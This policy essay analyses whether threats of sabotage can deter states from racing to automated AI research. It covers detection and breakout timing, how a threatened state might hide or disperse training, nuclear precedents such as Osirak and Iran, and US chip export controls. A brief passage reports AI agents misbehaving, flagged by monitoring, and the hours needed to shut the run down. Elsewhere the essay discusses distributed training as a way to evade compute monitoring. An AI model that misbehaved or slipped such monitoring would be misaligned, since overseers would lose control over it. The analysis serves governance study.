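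METR's work at Anthropic is probably the closest thing so far to an on-site inspection of automated AI research. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers, and METR found an acceleration that outsiders could not have measured. But Pistillo and colleagues note that most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and that METR's review dropped a planned check of how much computing power went to safety. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that details of the speedup could be "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). B would have even more reason to worry about what A's inspectors could learn. Successful inspections also carry a risk, because in Tan's model, proof that a rival is nearly ready can push a state to deploy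 first.

### Detection against breakout

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that states must be able to detect and respond to a dangerous project faster than the other side can complete a breakout. That means

detection time + decision time + response time < breakout time

The next table gives hypothetical examples. The figures are invented, though the eleven weeks for espionage match the length of METR's investigation.

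| Red line and monitoring | Detect | Decide | Disrupt | Total | Breakout | Weeks to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow recursion, spies only | 11 | 4 | 3 | 18 | 52 | 34 |
| Fast recursion, spies only | 11 | 4 | 3 | 18 | 8 | −10 |
| Fast recursion, inspectors on site | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| Cap on data-centre size, satellites | 20 | 12 | 6 | 38 | 104 | 66 |

If the recursion is slow, espionage may be enough to detect it in time. If it is fast, A responds too late even when inspectors notice it within two weeks, because its government takes another four weeks to decide what to do. A could cut those four weeks to one by settling its response in advance, which would leave two weeks to spare. But acting that quickly would leave less time for the second check that separates the one dangerous site from the five innocent ones. The data-centre cap leaves the most time, even though every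 step is slower, because B has to build and equip a large facility before it can break out.

Breakout time starts when B crosses the line. The calculation assumes that B doesn't slow detection by hiding its work, and that the first attempt at sabotage succeeds. With 66 weeks to spare, A could try several times, but with two weeks it might get only one attempt.

Stopping an AI project takes time even for the company that owns it. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged misbehaviour by AI agents within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Shutting down the run still took two and a half hours. A foreign government would first have to decide whether intervening was worth the risk of war, and then break into the data centre.

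States could also gain time by making breakout slower. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Dismantling them might not be enough if existing models can automate AI research, because breakout could then be quick even with limited computing power. States might have to delete those models and return to weaker ones. Inspectors can watch a data centre being dismantled, but they would struggle to confirm that nobody had kept a copy of a model.

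## How would a threatened state respond?

Suppose state A announces that it will sabotage any intelligence recursion in state B. B can give up the recursion, or it can go ahead and hide the project, harden it against attack, or rush to finish before A acts. B can combine the last three options, but each of the four affects the usable time for safety work differently.

### Comply

If B complies, it avoids a confrontation and keeps its ordinary AI industry, because MAIM's red line covers only the most dangerous projects. MIRI is sceptical of MAIM but thinks risk aversion could help it succeed. B might hold back even when racing has the higher expected value, if the most likely result of racing is a wider conflict or the loss of a huge investment.

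The main drawback of complying is giving up the chance to win. Wildeford and Delaney point out that an American government that accepted MAIM would lock in the present balance of power and forgo the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. Complying also takes effort, because private companies drive AI development and their work continues if B's government does nothing. MIRI suggests that a government might leave its companies alone for fear of spoiling whatever chance it has of winning.

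Safety researchers gain time if states A and B both hold back, but if only B does, the time they have depends on how fast A develops AI.

### Why halt if an attack costs no more?

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat would make B comply. Their central objection is that halting its AI programme would leave B essentially as badly off as an attack would, because B loses the programme either way. Similarly, if a vandal threatens to wreck a car unless the owner scraps it, the owner has little reason to obey, because refusing leaves at least a chance of keeping the car.

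This is a better argument against a broad red line than against a narrow one. If A forbids only a recursion, B gives up one project and can keep using its data centres to serve customers. Sabotage might destroy the data centres too. But if A forbids large data centres, B has to give up nearly everything an attack would destroy.

The objection also gets stronger as a project goes on. A state that abandons its plans before building anything saves billions of dollars, but one with a finished data centre and a nearly finished model would save much less by stopping.

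Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined racer has to spend money on protection, and that it reveals its intentions if it also refuses to negotiate. These effects make racing less attractive only if protection is expensive or doesn't work very well, and they don't make halting more attractive. If B can protect itself cheaply, it will spend the money and keep racing.

### Hide

B can protect a project from sabotage by keeping it secret, which also avoids openly defying anyone. But a single frontier data centre uses too much electricity to escape notice, so B would have to spread the work among smaller sites. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) expect two methods to make training runs harder to detect and shut down: distributed training, which links several computing clusters, and decentralised training, in which members of a community contribute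 computing power.

It is uncertain how well decentralised training would work at the frontier. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by the research group Epoch AI, found that the largest runs over the ordinary internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power behind the biggest models. A rough extrapolation from small experiments suggests that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a centralised run to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI thought decentralised training over the internet was technically feasible at frontier scale but didn't expect it to catch up with centralised training this decade.

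That forecast is only partly relevant to a hostile state because it concerns small companies and volunteer networks, which struggle to gather enough chips. A government could buy or requisition chips, so its main difficulty would be keeping thousands of sites secret. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that spreading training across many sites can defeat monitoring based on data centre size, but at a cost that rises sharply near the frontier. Rahman also concludes that chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections could restore detection.

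*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling up, the physical signs of a frontier run could fade within a decade. A threat that depends on finding big data centres would weaken over the same period.

If B hides its training run, that probably reduces the usable time for safety work. Inefficient training might slow B down, but safety researchers outside the project wouldn't know how long they had and couldn't study its models. Secrecy also makes A's mistakes more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a state that considers firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly concludes that a rival is training its best model there. Perhaps it makes this mistake because the rival has started hiding its work.

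### Harden

The most obvious way to protect a data centre is to bury it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. If an ordinary site takes two years, B would wait six to ten years. This would be a large gain in time if B did no dangerous research until the bunker was ready, but B could keep training above ground while it dug.

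Spreading a training run across several large sites is much cheaper. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical ten-gigawatt run, which would draw more power than some American states. The run would be split among 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days.

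These sites would still be easy to find, since each would draw hundreds of megawatts. A would have more buildings to destroy but might not need to destroy them all, because in this design the sites have to exchange results every few seconds, so a failure at one could hold up the others.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) tests a remedy that divides the chips into groups, each of which trains a copy of the model and regularly combines its results with the others. If one group fails, the others continue. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, splitting a single group into sixteen raised the share of time the chips did useful work from 40% to 86%.

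These simulated failures were random hardware faults, whereas a saboteur would choose its targets and could attack several sites at once or corrupt software they all share. The simulation is decent evidence that a dispersed run could survive losing a data centre, but only weak evidence about a planned sabotage campaign.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get enough power for it, because spreading computing across several sites requires more permits and more complicated engineering. A believable threat of attack would give companies a reason to spread out anyway. MAIM could then weaken one of the conditions it relies on, the concentration of AI computing in a few vulnerable places.

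Hendrycks and Khoja's reply therefore looks only partly right. Burying data centers is slow, and protecting a company against spies, hackers and disloyal staff would burden its research. But spreading a training run across sites so that it can survive the loss of one might add little burden. Dispersal also reveals less about B's intentions than a bunker does, because companies already have an innocent reason for it. Ten gigawatts of electricity is hard to find in one place.

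Even a bunker wouldn't prove that B was planning to dominate anyone. Mazarr has since recommended hiding, dispersing and hardening American AI facilities to discourage attacks on them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Supporters of MAIM, by contrast, want data centres to stay vulnerable. One of them, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggested that states might agree to keep their computing power centralised even when they no longer needed to.

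The two sides disagree partly about which outcome is most important to prevent. Hardening makes a surprise attack less tempting, but it also lets a dangerous project continue. Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of AI progress. The strategy might keep the peace, but it wouldn't by itself give safety researchers more time.

### When only missiles are left

Better computer security makes it harder for criminals or hostile governments to steal a dangerous model, but it also removes the mildest ways of enforcing a red line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that well-funded projects could use large numbers of AIs to fix flaws in their software, while better surveillance and physical security keep saboteurs out. If B could block both hacking and covert sabotage, A could threaten it only with missiles, a situation they call "dangerously unstable".

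A could no longer give a limited warning by corrupting some data or shutting down a few machines. It would have to choose between accepting B's project and bombing B's territory. B might well go ahead, expecting A to accept the project, but A could bomb B if it believed its own survival was at stake.

B's defences wouldn't have to be perfect for this to happen. A's hackers might be less skilled than other countries', or they might get in but do too little damage to matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that cyberattacks have rarely had very large effects, even in wars involving leading cyber powers. But they do not claim to know whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, which could strengthen both.

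### Hurry

If B reaches superintelligence before A attacks, it may be able to block the attack. Rehman and colleagues think this gives the faster state a veto over its rival's threat. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers, adds that a state that became dominant through AI could limit or eliminate its rivals' AI programmes. Winning the race might therefore remove the threat permanently, whereas hiding and hardening protect B's project for a while.

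Hurrying also cuts the time for safety work more directly than any other response. It leaves B less time to test its systems, and A may decide that it has to race too, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn.

Mutual suspicion could make this worse. In the "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" that Rehman and colleagues fear, each state would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". If one state sent hackers to investigate a harmless project, the other might think sabotage was about to begin and speed up, even though neither wanted a war or a race.

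However, hurrying protects B from an attack only if B can finish before A responds. Suppose A needs 18 weeks to respond, as in the earlier example where it relied on spies. B would finish first if it cut a recursion from 20 weeks to 16, but cutting one from 52 weeks to 40 would do little good because A would still have plenty of time. If a recursion takes months to years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a modest speedup will often be useless, provided that A is watching closely.

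Mazarr's later essay also weakens the argument about a veto. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than others, so no single advance would give a country absolute dominance. If he is right, B cannot count on reaching a point where it is safe from attack. But he also says perceptions matter at least as much as reality. A government could hurry towards a decisive moment that never comes, particularly if supporters of MAIM had persuaded it that such a moment was near.

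### What makes each response likely

No government has yet faced an explicit threat to sabotage its AI projects, so these judgments rest on argument rather than past cases.

| Response | Most likely when | Effect on usable time |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Breakout is far off, B has not yet spent much on the project, and B can see that A is holding back too | Adds time while both hold back |
| Hide | A relies on satellites and lacks a count of B's chips, and B wants to avoid an open dispute | Probably subtracts time |
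| Harden | B expects a long rivalry and has time to build defences | Adds some time if protection slows research, but makes later threats more violent |
| Hurry | B thinks it can finish before A responds, or believes A is already racing | Subtracts time, often for both states |

The size of the leader's margin can encourage either restraint or defection. Delaney argues that the gap between two countries' capabilities matters more than whether one has crossed a particular threshold, and that a country that stays nearly level is unlikely to lose its power. Two closely matched states therefore have less to fear from each other, as long as neither expects a recursion to open a gap suddenly. A state with a long lead can pause without losing first place, but it is also the most likely to think it can finish before anyone stops it.

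B can comply more easily when breakout is years away, because it would still have time to restart its project if it discovered that A had been cheating. A's threat is therefore more likely to restrain B if A makes it early, provided B's leaders already take superintelligence seriously.

Trust also affects the RAND objection. If B halts while A secretly continues, B may end up worse off than if both had kept racing and sabotaging each other, because sabotage would at least have set back A's project too. B needs some assurance about A's research before halting can look better than defiance.

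A leader without that assurance might combine several responses. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy of threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardening data centres and concealing how far research has got. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without strong coordination on red lines and escalation. The strategy would keep a decisive American victory possible, so China would have trouble believing it was only defensive.

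## Does a state that is stopped come back better resourced?

A state that gives in to a threat can try again later. Some critics of deterrence argue that the state's next attempt will be faster and harder to stop, because in the meantime it can gather chips, researchers and money, adopt better algorithms, and build the political will to finish the project.

AI hardware and methods improve every year, so any state that waits will have more to work with when it resumes. It will still reach superintelligence later than it would have without the threat, though its rivals may get less warning. A more serious possibility is that the threat provokes the state into spending far more than it had planned, in which case it could finish sooner than if everyone had left it alone. The effect of ordinary growth can be calculated, but evidence on provocation has to come from history.

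### What two years of growth can do

A project's effective compute is the computing power of its hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose state B halts a project for two years, and each year its usable hardware doubles and its algorithms become three times as efficient. B then has 4 times the hardware and algorithms that are 9 times as efficient, so it resumes with 36 times the effective compute.

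If the project had needed another year of computation, it would now need about ten days. B would finish in just over two years instead of one, so the threat would have delayed B by about a year. But in the earlier example where state A relied on spies, A needed 18 weeks to respond, so it could have stopped the year-long run but not the ten-day one. Ten days is too low an estimate, because B's staff would still need time to set up the run and fix problems, and extra chips don't shorten that work much. Even so, a long pause can undermine the threat that produced it, unless A also limits B's stock of chips.

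Actual growth may be faster than in this example. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the total computing power of the world's AI chips had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. In 2024 its researchers estimated that better algorithms halve the computation needed to train an equally good language model about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At the central rates, two years would multiply effective compute by about 87, or by anything from 36 to 300 across the plausible range for algorithms. The algorithmic estimate covers 2012 to 2023, before AI agents did much of the research, so it may be too low now. The hardware estimate covers the whole world, and a single threatened state's computing power could easily grow more slowly.

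The result is very different if A destroys B's data centres instead of threatening them. The next table uses the simpler rates again, on the assumption that an attack destroys 90% of B's chips.

| What happens to B over the two years | Hardware | Algorithms | Effective compute at restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| B halts the project but keeps buying chips | × 4 | × 9 | 36 times the original |
| B halts the project and stops buying chips | × 1 | × 9 | 9 times |
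| An attack destroys 90% of the chips, and B then doubles its stock each year | × 0.4 | × 9 | 3.6 times |
| An attack destroys 90% of the chips, and B cannot replace them | × 0.1 | × 9 | 0.9 times |

Even in the bottom row, better algorithms almost make up for losing nine in ten chips. The third row may favour the attacker too much, since a rich state could rebuild faster by placing a larger order. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists, among its unanswered questions, how long a state would need to build a data centre or make its own chips from different starting points.

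Under MAIM, a compliant state B belongs in the top row because it could keep buying chips for its commercial services throughout the pause. It would have the most resources if it later decided to stop complying.

### Does waiting favour the leader or the laggard?

If both states wait, both gain effective compute, and the race changes if one state's compute grows faster than the other's. In a 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters, Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China had about 15%, a ratio of five to one. If hardware doubles every year in both countries, the ratio stays at five to one. If China's hardware triples each year while America's doubles, the ratio falls to about 2.2 to one after two years.

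Algorithmic progress tends to help the laggard, because it can read about the leader's new methods, hire people who know them or steal them, while the leader has to invent its own. If the pause also caps the leader's capability, the laggard can use the time to catch up. A pause that binds both equally therefore probably favours the laggard, unless the leader expands its hardware faster. The leader would then have more chips when the pause ended, and could advance quickly.

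A leading state would therefore like to stop its rival and carry on, while a lagging state would like both to stop so it can catch up. The ratio of their compute matters less for safety researchers, because if both states resume training with 36 times the effective compute, both are much closer to the forbidden capability.

### Osirak

The most studied case of provocation is Israel's attack on Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israeli F-16s destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it started operating. Many American and Israeli officials have called the raid a success, and former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak credited it with delaying Iraq by up to 15 years.

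*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) argues that the attack on the Osiraq reactor gained very little time, because the reactor was unlikely to have produced a bomb. Estimates of how much plutonium it could make ranged from 1 kg a year (the CIA) to 8 kg (Israel), and even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg. French technicians worked at the site every day. To divert enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times without the technicians noticing. If they had noticed, France could have cut off the fuel.

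What Iraq did next is closer to the critics' fear.

| | Before the attack | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 400 | 7,000 |
| Money | $400 million | $10 billion |
| Main route to a bomb | Plutonium from the reactor | Enriched uranium |
| Visibility | French technicians and international inspectors at the reactor | A secret programme alongside the inspected sites |

The staff and budget figures may be unreliable, because Reiter takes them from two Iraqi scientists, Khidhir Hamza and Jafar Dhia Jafar, and several people who knew the programme accuse Hamza of exaggerating. Reiter also gives no period for either budget figure, so the two may not cover the same number of years. But other evidence points the same way. In September 1981 Saddam Hussein brought back his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar, whom he had imprisoned, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel.

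Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, goes further, concluding from new Iraqi sources that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, quotes her description of the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized". Reiter thinks that effort was more substantial, since Saddam had told his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter agree that Iraq tried harder after the attack than before.

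Analysts disagree about whether the raid delayed Iraq's programme. Braut-Hegghammer finds that it pushed Iraq onto a harder, slower technical route. According to Carpenter and Grufman, her study also concludes that the need for secrecy slowed the programme. Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, and the analyst Jeremy Tamsett takes this as proof that the raid worked. Reiter replies that Iraqi scientists had not yet solved several problems of weapon design, so they would have had no bomb in 1991 even with plenty of plutonium.

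Iraq was getting closer to a bomb by August 1990, when it had one working centrifuge (a machine for enriching uranium) and equipment to make more. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994, and the former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that by 1997 Iraq could have produced enough for three bombs a year. Hamza has claimed that Iraq would have had one bomb by 1990 if Israel had not attacked, and that after the attack it was on course for six a year. He is an unreliable source, but if he is right, the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by several years but left Iraq with a much larger programme.

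The war that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and the inspectors who arrived afterwards, ended that programme. Fields thinks that without the invasion Iraq could very possibly have had a nuclear weapon capability by the mid-to-late 1990s. If Israel gained any time, it proved useful because Saddam decided nine years later, for other reasons, to invade Kuwait.

A second raid would also have been harder. According to Reiter, the KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their factories, hide sources of heat from satellites, and design walls that would blow away and leave the rest of a building standing. A 2004 thesis summarised in History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* is more favourable to the raid and to strikes that buy time, but accepts that the benefit comes only once, because governments then disperse and protect what they build next.

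### Syria and Stuxnet

Syria is the best case against the critics. On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor that American officials later identified as a reactor built with North Korean help. Syria denied this and cleared the site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor, and no evidence has emerged that Syria tried to replace it.

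Syria may have had several reasons for not rebuilding its reactor. It had little nuclear industry of its own and depended on a foreign supplier whose involvement was now exposed. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, so President Assad could ignore it without looking weak at home. Civil war broke out in 2011, making a new reactor a low priority. The first reason applies best to AI. A state that imports all its chips would depend on foreign suppliers much as Syria did, unlike a state with its own chip factories.

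The Stuxnet worm did little to shrink Iran's nuclear programme. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and kept installing new ones, raising the total from about 8,700 in late 2009 to about 19,000 four years later. The programme might have expanded faster without the worm. Ivanka Barzashka argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the attack may even have helped Iran by alerting it to weaknesses in its security.

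The number of centrifuges fell only after the 2015 nuclear agreement, under which Iran removed about two-thirds of them in return for sanctions relief. Stuxnet arguably helped gain time for that agreement, which collapsed after the United States withdrew in 2018. In April 2021 an explosion, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged the enrichment plant at Natanz. Within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, its highest level ever and close to the 90% used in weapons. President Rouhani presented this as a response to the sabotage.

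### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a second, longer war in February 2026. On 5 December 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth said the two campaigns would ensure that Iran never gets a nuclear weapon, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Mỹ tuyên bố hai chiến dịch quân sự "lịch sử"*, a Vietnamese report relaying Al Jazeera. Most other recent assessments are less confident.

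Much of Iran's uranium may have survived the attacks. The IAEA estimates that Iran had more than 400 kg of near weapons-grade material before the first attacks, but it no longer knows what happened to it. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) describes a confidential November 2026 report in which the agency said it did not know the exact location of a plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan. The missing stock might be enough for up to ten bombs after further processing, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

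Iran also keeps its expertise. In Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan*, Ephraim Asculai, who spent four decades at Israel's atomic energy commission, says that Iran has all the people and knowledge it needs to rebuild, and most if not all of the equipment. He says the attacks caused a substantial delay but is not certain that the damage will add more than another two or three years. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) reports more construction in 2026 at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground nuclear site, than at any earlier point in the site's history.

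Iran's political will to build a nuclear weapon seems to have grown. American intelligence agencies believe that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is more interested in a weapon than his father was, according to a New York Times story relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*. A report in the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, relayed in Wattan News Agency's *تقرير إسرائيلي*, says the new leadership has given preliminary orders to resume work on a weapon. But it also says that Iran is short of raw materials and imported components and has lost important parts of its steel and petrochemical industries.

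Iran in late 2026 therefore fits only half of the critics' argument. Its leaders probably want a bomb more than they did before, but they have fewer resources to build one. One would expect this from attacks on a country's wider industry. Iraq in the 1980s was different, because Israel destroyed a single reactor and left the rest of the economy alone.

Iran's missile force gives a rough idea of how fast an attacked state can recover. Iran fully rebuilt its arsenal in the eight months between the two wars, according to a former American defence official quoted in Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*. It is rebuilding again after the second campaign, but more slowly and largely from parts it had stored beforehand. Repeated attacks may wear down a state's capacity to recover even if the first one doesn't. However, the comparison is limited because missiles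 are much easier to replace than enrichment plants.

Iran fits less well with the claim that threats of sabotage encourage states to accept inspections. It has kept inspectors out of its enrichment sites since June 2025. It told the IAEA that talks on their return could not resume while the American president kept threatening further attacks, according to Mehr News Agency's *غروسي يتخذ موقفًا ضد إيران من جديد*. The Assembly of Experts, the body that chooses the supreme leader, now says it is necessary to study leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Lebanon 24's *طهران تربط التفتيش النووي بضمانات أمنية.. والوكالة الدولية تحذّر*. Because Iran has been bombed, its government may expect less from cooperation than a state that has only been threatened.

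### States that stopped without an attack

Iraq, Syria and Iran are a small and unusual sample. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys cases where states bombed nuclear facilities or considered doing so, and finds that actual attacks are relatively rare. In *Attacking the Atom*, he and Sarah Kreps examine the consequences of attacks and weigh the claim that force is ineffective against the possibility that it delays proliferation enough to justify keeping it as an option.

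*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by the same pair, examines which nuclear programmes were attacked between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to strike, or seriously consider it, when they had already fought the other country, when it was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. The countries that get bombed are therefore often the ones that already had the strongest reasons to want nuclear weapons. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s and might have expanded its programme even if Osirak had survived.

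Threats that involved no bombing led other states to give up nuclear ambitions. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller finds that after Congress made American sanctions against would-be nuclear states credible in the late 1970s, they deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting a programme. That left mostly isolated regimes to pursue the bomb and be punished for it. Sanctions rarely stopped a programme already under way, so looking only at the cases where Washington imposed them would wrongly suggest that they don't work.

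Gene Gerzhoy makes a related argument about allies in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015). In the 1960s the United States signaled to West Germany that it might lose American military protection if it sought its own nuclear weapons, and would keep that protection if it didn't. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and has never gone back on it. The promise was as important as the threat, because West Germany feared the Soviet Union and would have had even more reason to want a bomb without American protection.

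Taiwan halted sensitive nuclear work under American pressure in the 1970s and secretly resumed some of it in the 1980s. The United States shut the programme down in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been spying for the CIA defected. Taiwan's second attempt was no harder to stop than the first, because the United States had an informant inside the programme and Taiwan still needed American protection.

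These cases point to a selection problem. Suppose 20 governments are considering building a bomb, and a threat dissuades 15 of them. The other five go ahead and are attacked, and four of them rebuild on a larger scale. A historian who studies only the attacks finds that 80% of the targets came back stronger, but the figure is 20% among all the governments that faced the threat.

The opposite mistake, crediting the threat with too much restraint, is just as easy to make. Perhaps ten of the 15 governments would have dropped the idea anyway, because bombs are expensive and their leaders were never very keen. The threat would then have restrained only five governments and provoked four. Nobody can observe what a government would have done without a threat, so estimates of how well deterrence works depend heavily on guesses about it.

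### What carries over to AI

Miller's and Gerzhoy's results don't apply well to the rivalry between the United States and China. The states that held back relied on Washington for trade or protection, whereas the two superpowers don't protect each other and both have nuclear weapons. The results are more relevant to smaller countries that want to host large data centres and need American chips and goodwill to do so.

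Of the parallels with the nuclear cases, the survival of knowledge probably applies best to AI. Most of the people who knew how to rebuild the bombed buildings in Iraq and Iran survived, and the same would be true of a data centre. A trained model is also like Iran's missing uranium, because if a copy of its files survives, B can run it on new chips without repeating the training. The files are much easier to hide than 400 kg of uranium, but they lose their value faster. Uranium stays enriched for millions of years, whereas a model that was dangerous in 2026 may look ordinary by 2029.

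A weapons programme brings in no revenue, so a government that pauses one has good reason to stop paying for it. AI companies have customers, and during a pause they would go on selling their services, buying chips and hiring researchers. The resources available for a second attempt would therefore grow without any politician deciding that they should. Iraq needed Saddam's orders to go from 400 scientists to 7,000, but a similar expansion in AI could happen in the ordinary course of business.

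Private companies also make it harder for a government to abandon restraint in a single decision. Saddam could release a physicist from prison and put him in charge of a secret programme within months. A government that wanted a recursion might have to persuade or compel several competing companies, whose staff could leave or talk to journalists. This is more of an obstacle in some countries than in others, and it disappears if the companies want the recursion themselves.

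The speed of AI progress strengthens the critics' argument. Iraq was still some way from a bomb after ten years of work and enormous spending, and enriching uranium was not getting about three times easier every year, as training AI is. During a two-year pause, an AI project could become one that A can no longer stop. But the same speed would hurt a state that lost its chips and could not replace them, because its rivals would keep pulling further ahead.

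Much therefore depends on whether B can get chips during the pause. Syria lost its reactor and its supplier together and did not recover. Only a few companies make the best AI chips, so the states that control them could try to put B in the same position. But a government cut off from foreign chips has a strong reason to build its own chip factories, and once it has them, the next threat to its supply will matter much less.

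## Have chip export controls slowed China or spurred it on?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the closest thing in AI to a real test of what happens when one power tries to hold another back. They limit how much computing power Chinese companies can get, as an attack on their data centres would.

The export controls are a very incomplete test of deterrence. They carry no threat of attack, and Washington has not offered to lift them if China gives up an intelligence recursion or any other project, so China cannot escape them by holding back. They also work slowly and give China years to adapt, whereas missiles could destroy a data centre in an afternoon. Their record is therefore evidence of how much a chip shortage slows a rival and how the rival responds to pressure, but not of whether a threat would persuade it to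 stop.

### Rules and reversals

The 2022 rules covered the most powerful chips, so Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, made weaker ones for China. In October 2023 a second rule banned exports to third countries if the chips were for a company based in China. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), that rule did not expressly cover renting chips. Chinese companies could still pay to use the best chips in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries, whose chip imports rose sharply.

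American policy changed direction several times after that. In March 2025 the United States blacklisted more than 50 Chinese organisations. In April it halted sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Detailed rules in January 2026 capped exports to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers, and a 25% tariff applied to the chips (Financial Express, 2026, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*).

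By then China was itself restricting imports to encourage its companies to use Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s ended up in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping them without explanation.

The United States closed the rental gap in the same week. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which is very few by the standards of frontier AI.

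### Less computing power

A developer with too few chips has to train smaller models, take longer over each one or run fewer experiments. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest training runs behind released Chinese models used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As of October 2026, none of these runs was thought to have reached 10²⁶.

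Epoch AI's 2025 survey put China's share of the computing power in large clusters at about 15%. A count by country leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the share those companies used was probably higher.

Chinese chips are also much weaker. Based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Nvidia's Rubin R200 does very roughly 20 times as much low-precision arithmetic per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT, and moves data in and out of memory about five times as fast. China could compensate by using more chips if its factories made enough, but reliable public figures for their output are scarce. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that China's main constraint is its volume of advanced chips and memory, and doubts that plentiful electricity can make up for the shortage. She adds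 that the shortage makes it harder to recruit researchers, because they have less freedom to try out ideas.

The companies' behaviour also suggests the shortage is real. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it lost access to rented chips. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Lau has an interest in looser rules, but companies don't usually complain about losing something they don't need.

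### How the pressure could backfire

A ban on American chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers who can't buy elsewhere. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Chinese chips already dominated the home market when the first H200s arrived in August. DeepSeek is adapting its software to run on Huawei's chips. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* reports that Zhipu trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips, which, if true, would be the best example of self-reliance. But a shortage of foreign chips has reportedly delayed Zhipu's releases, so the company does not seem to be self-reliant yet.

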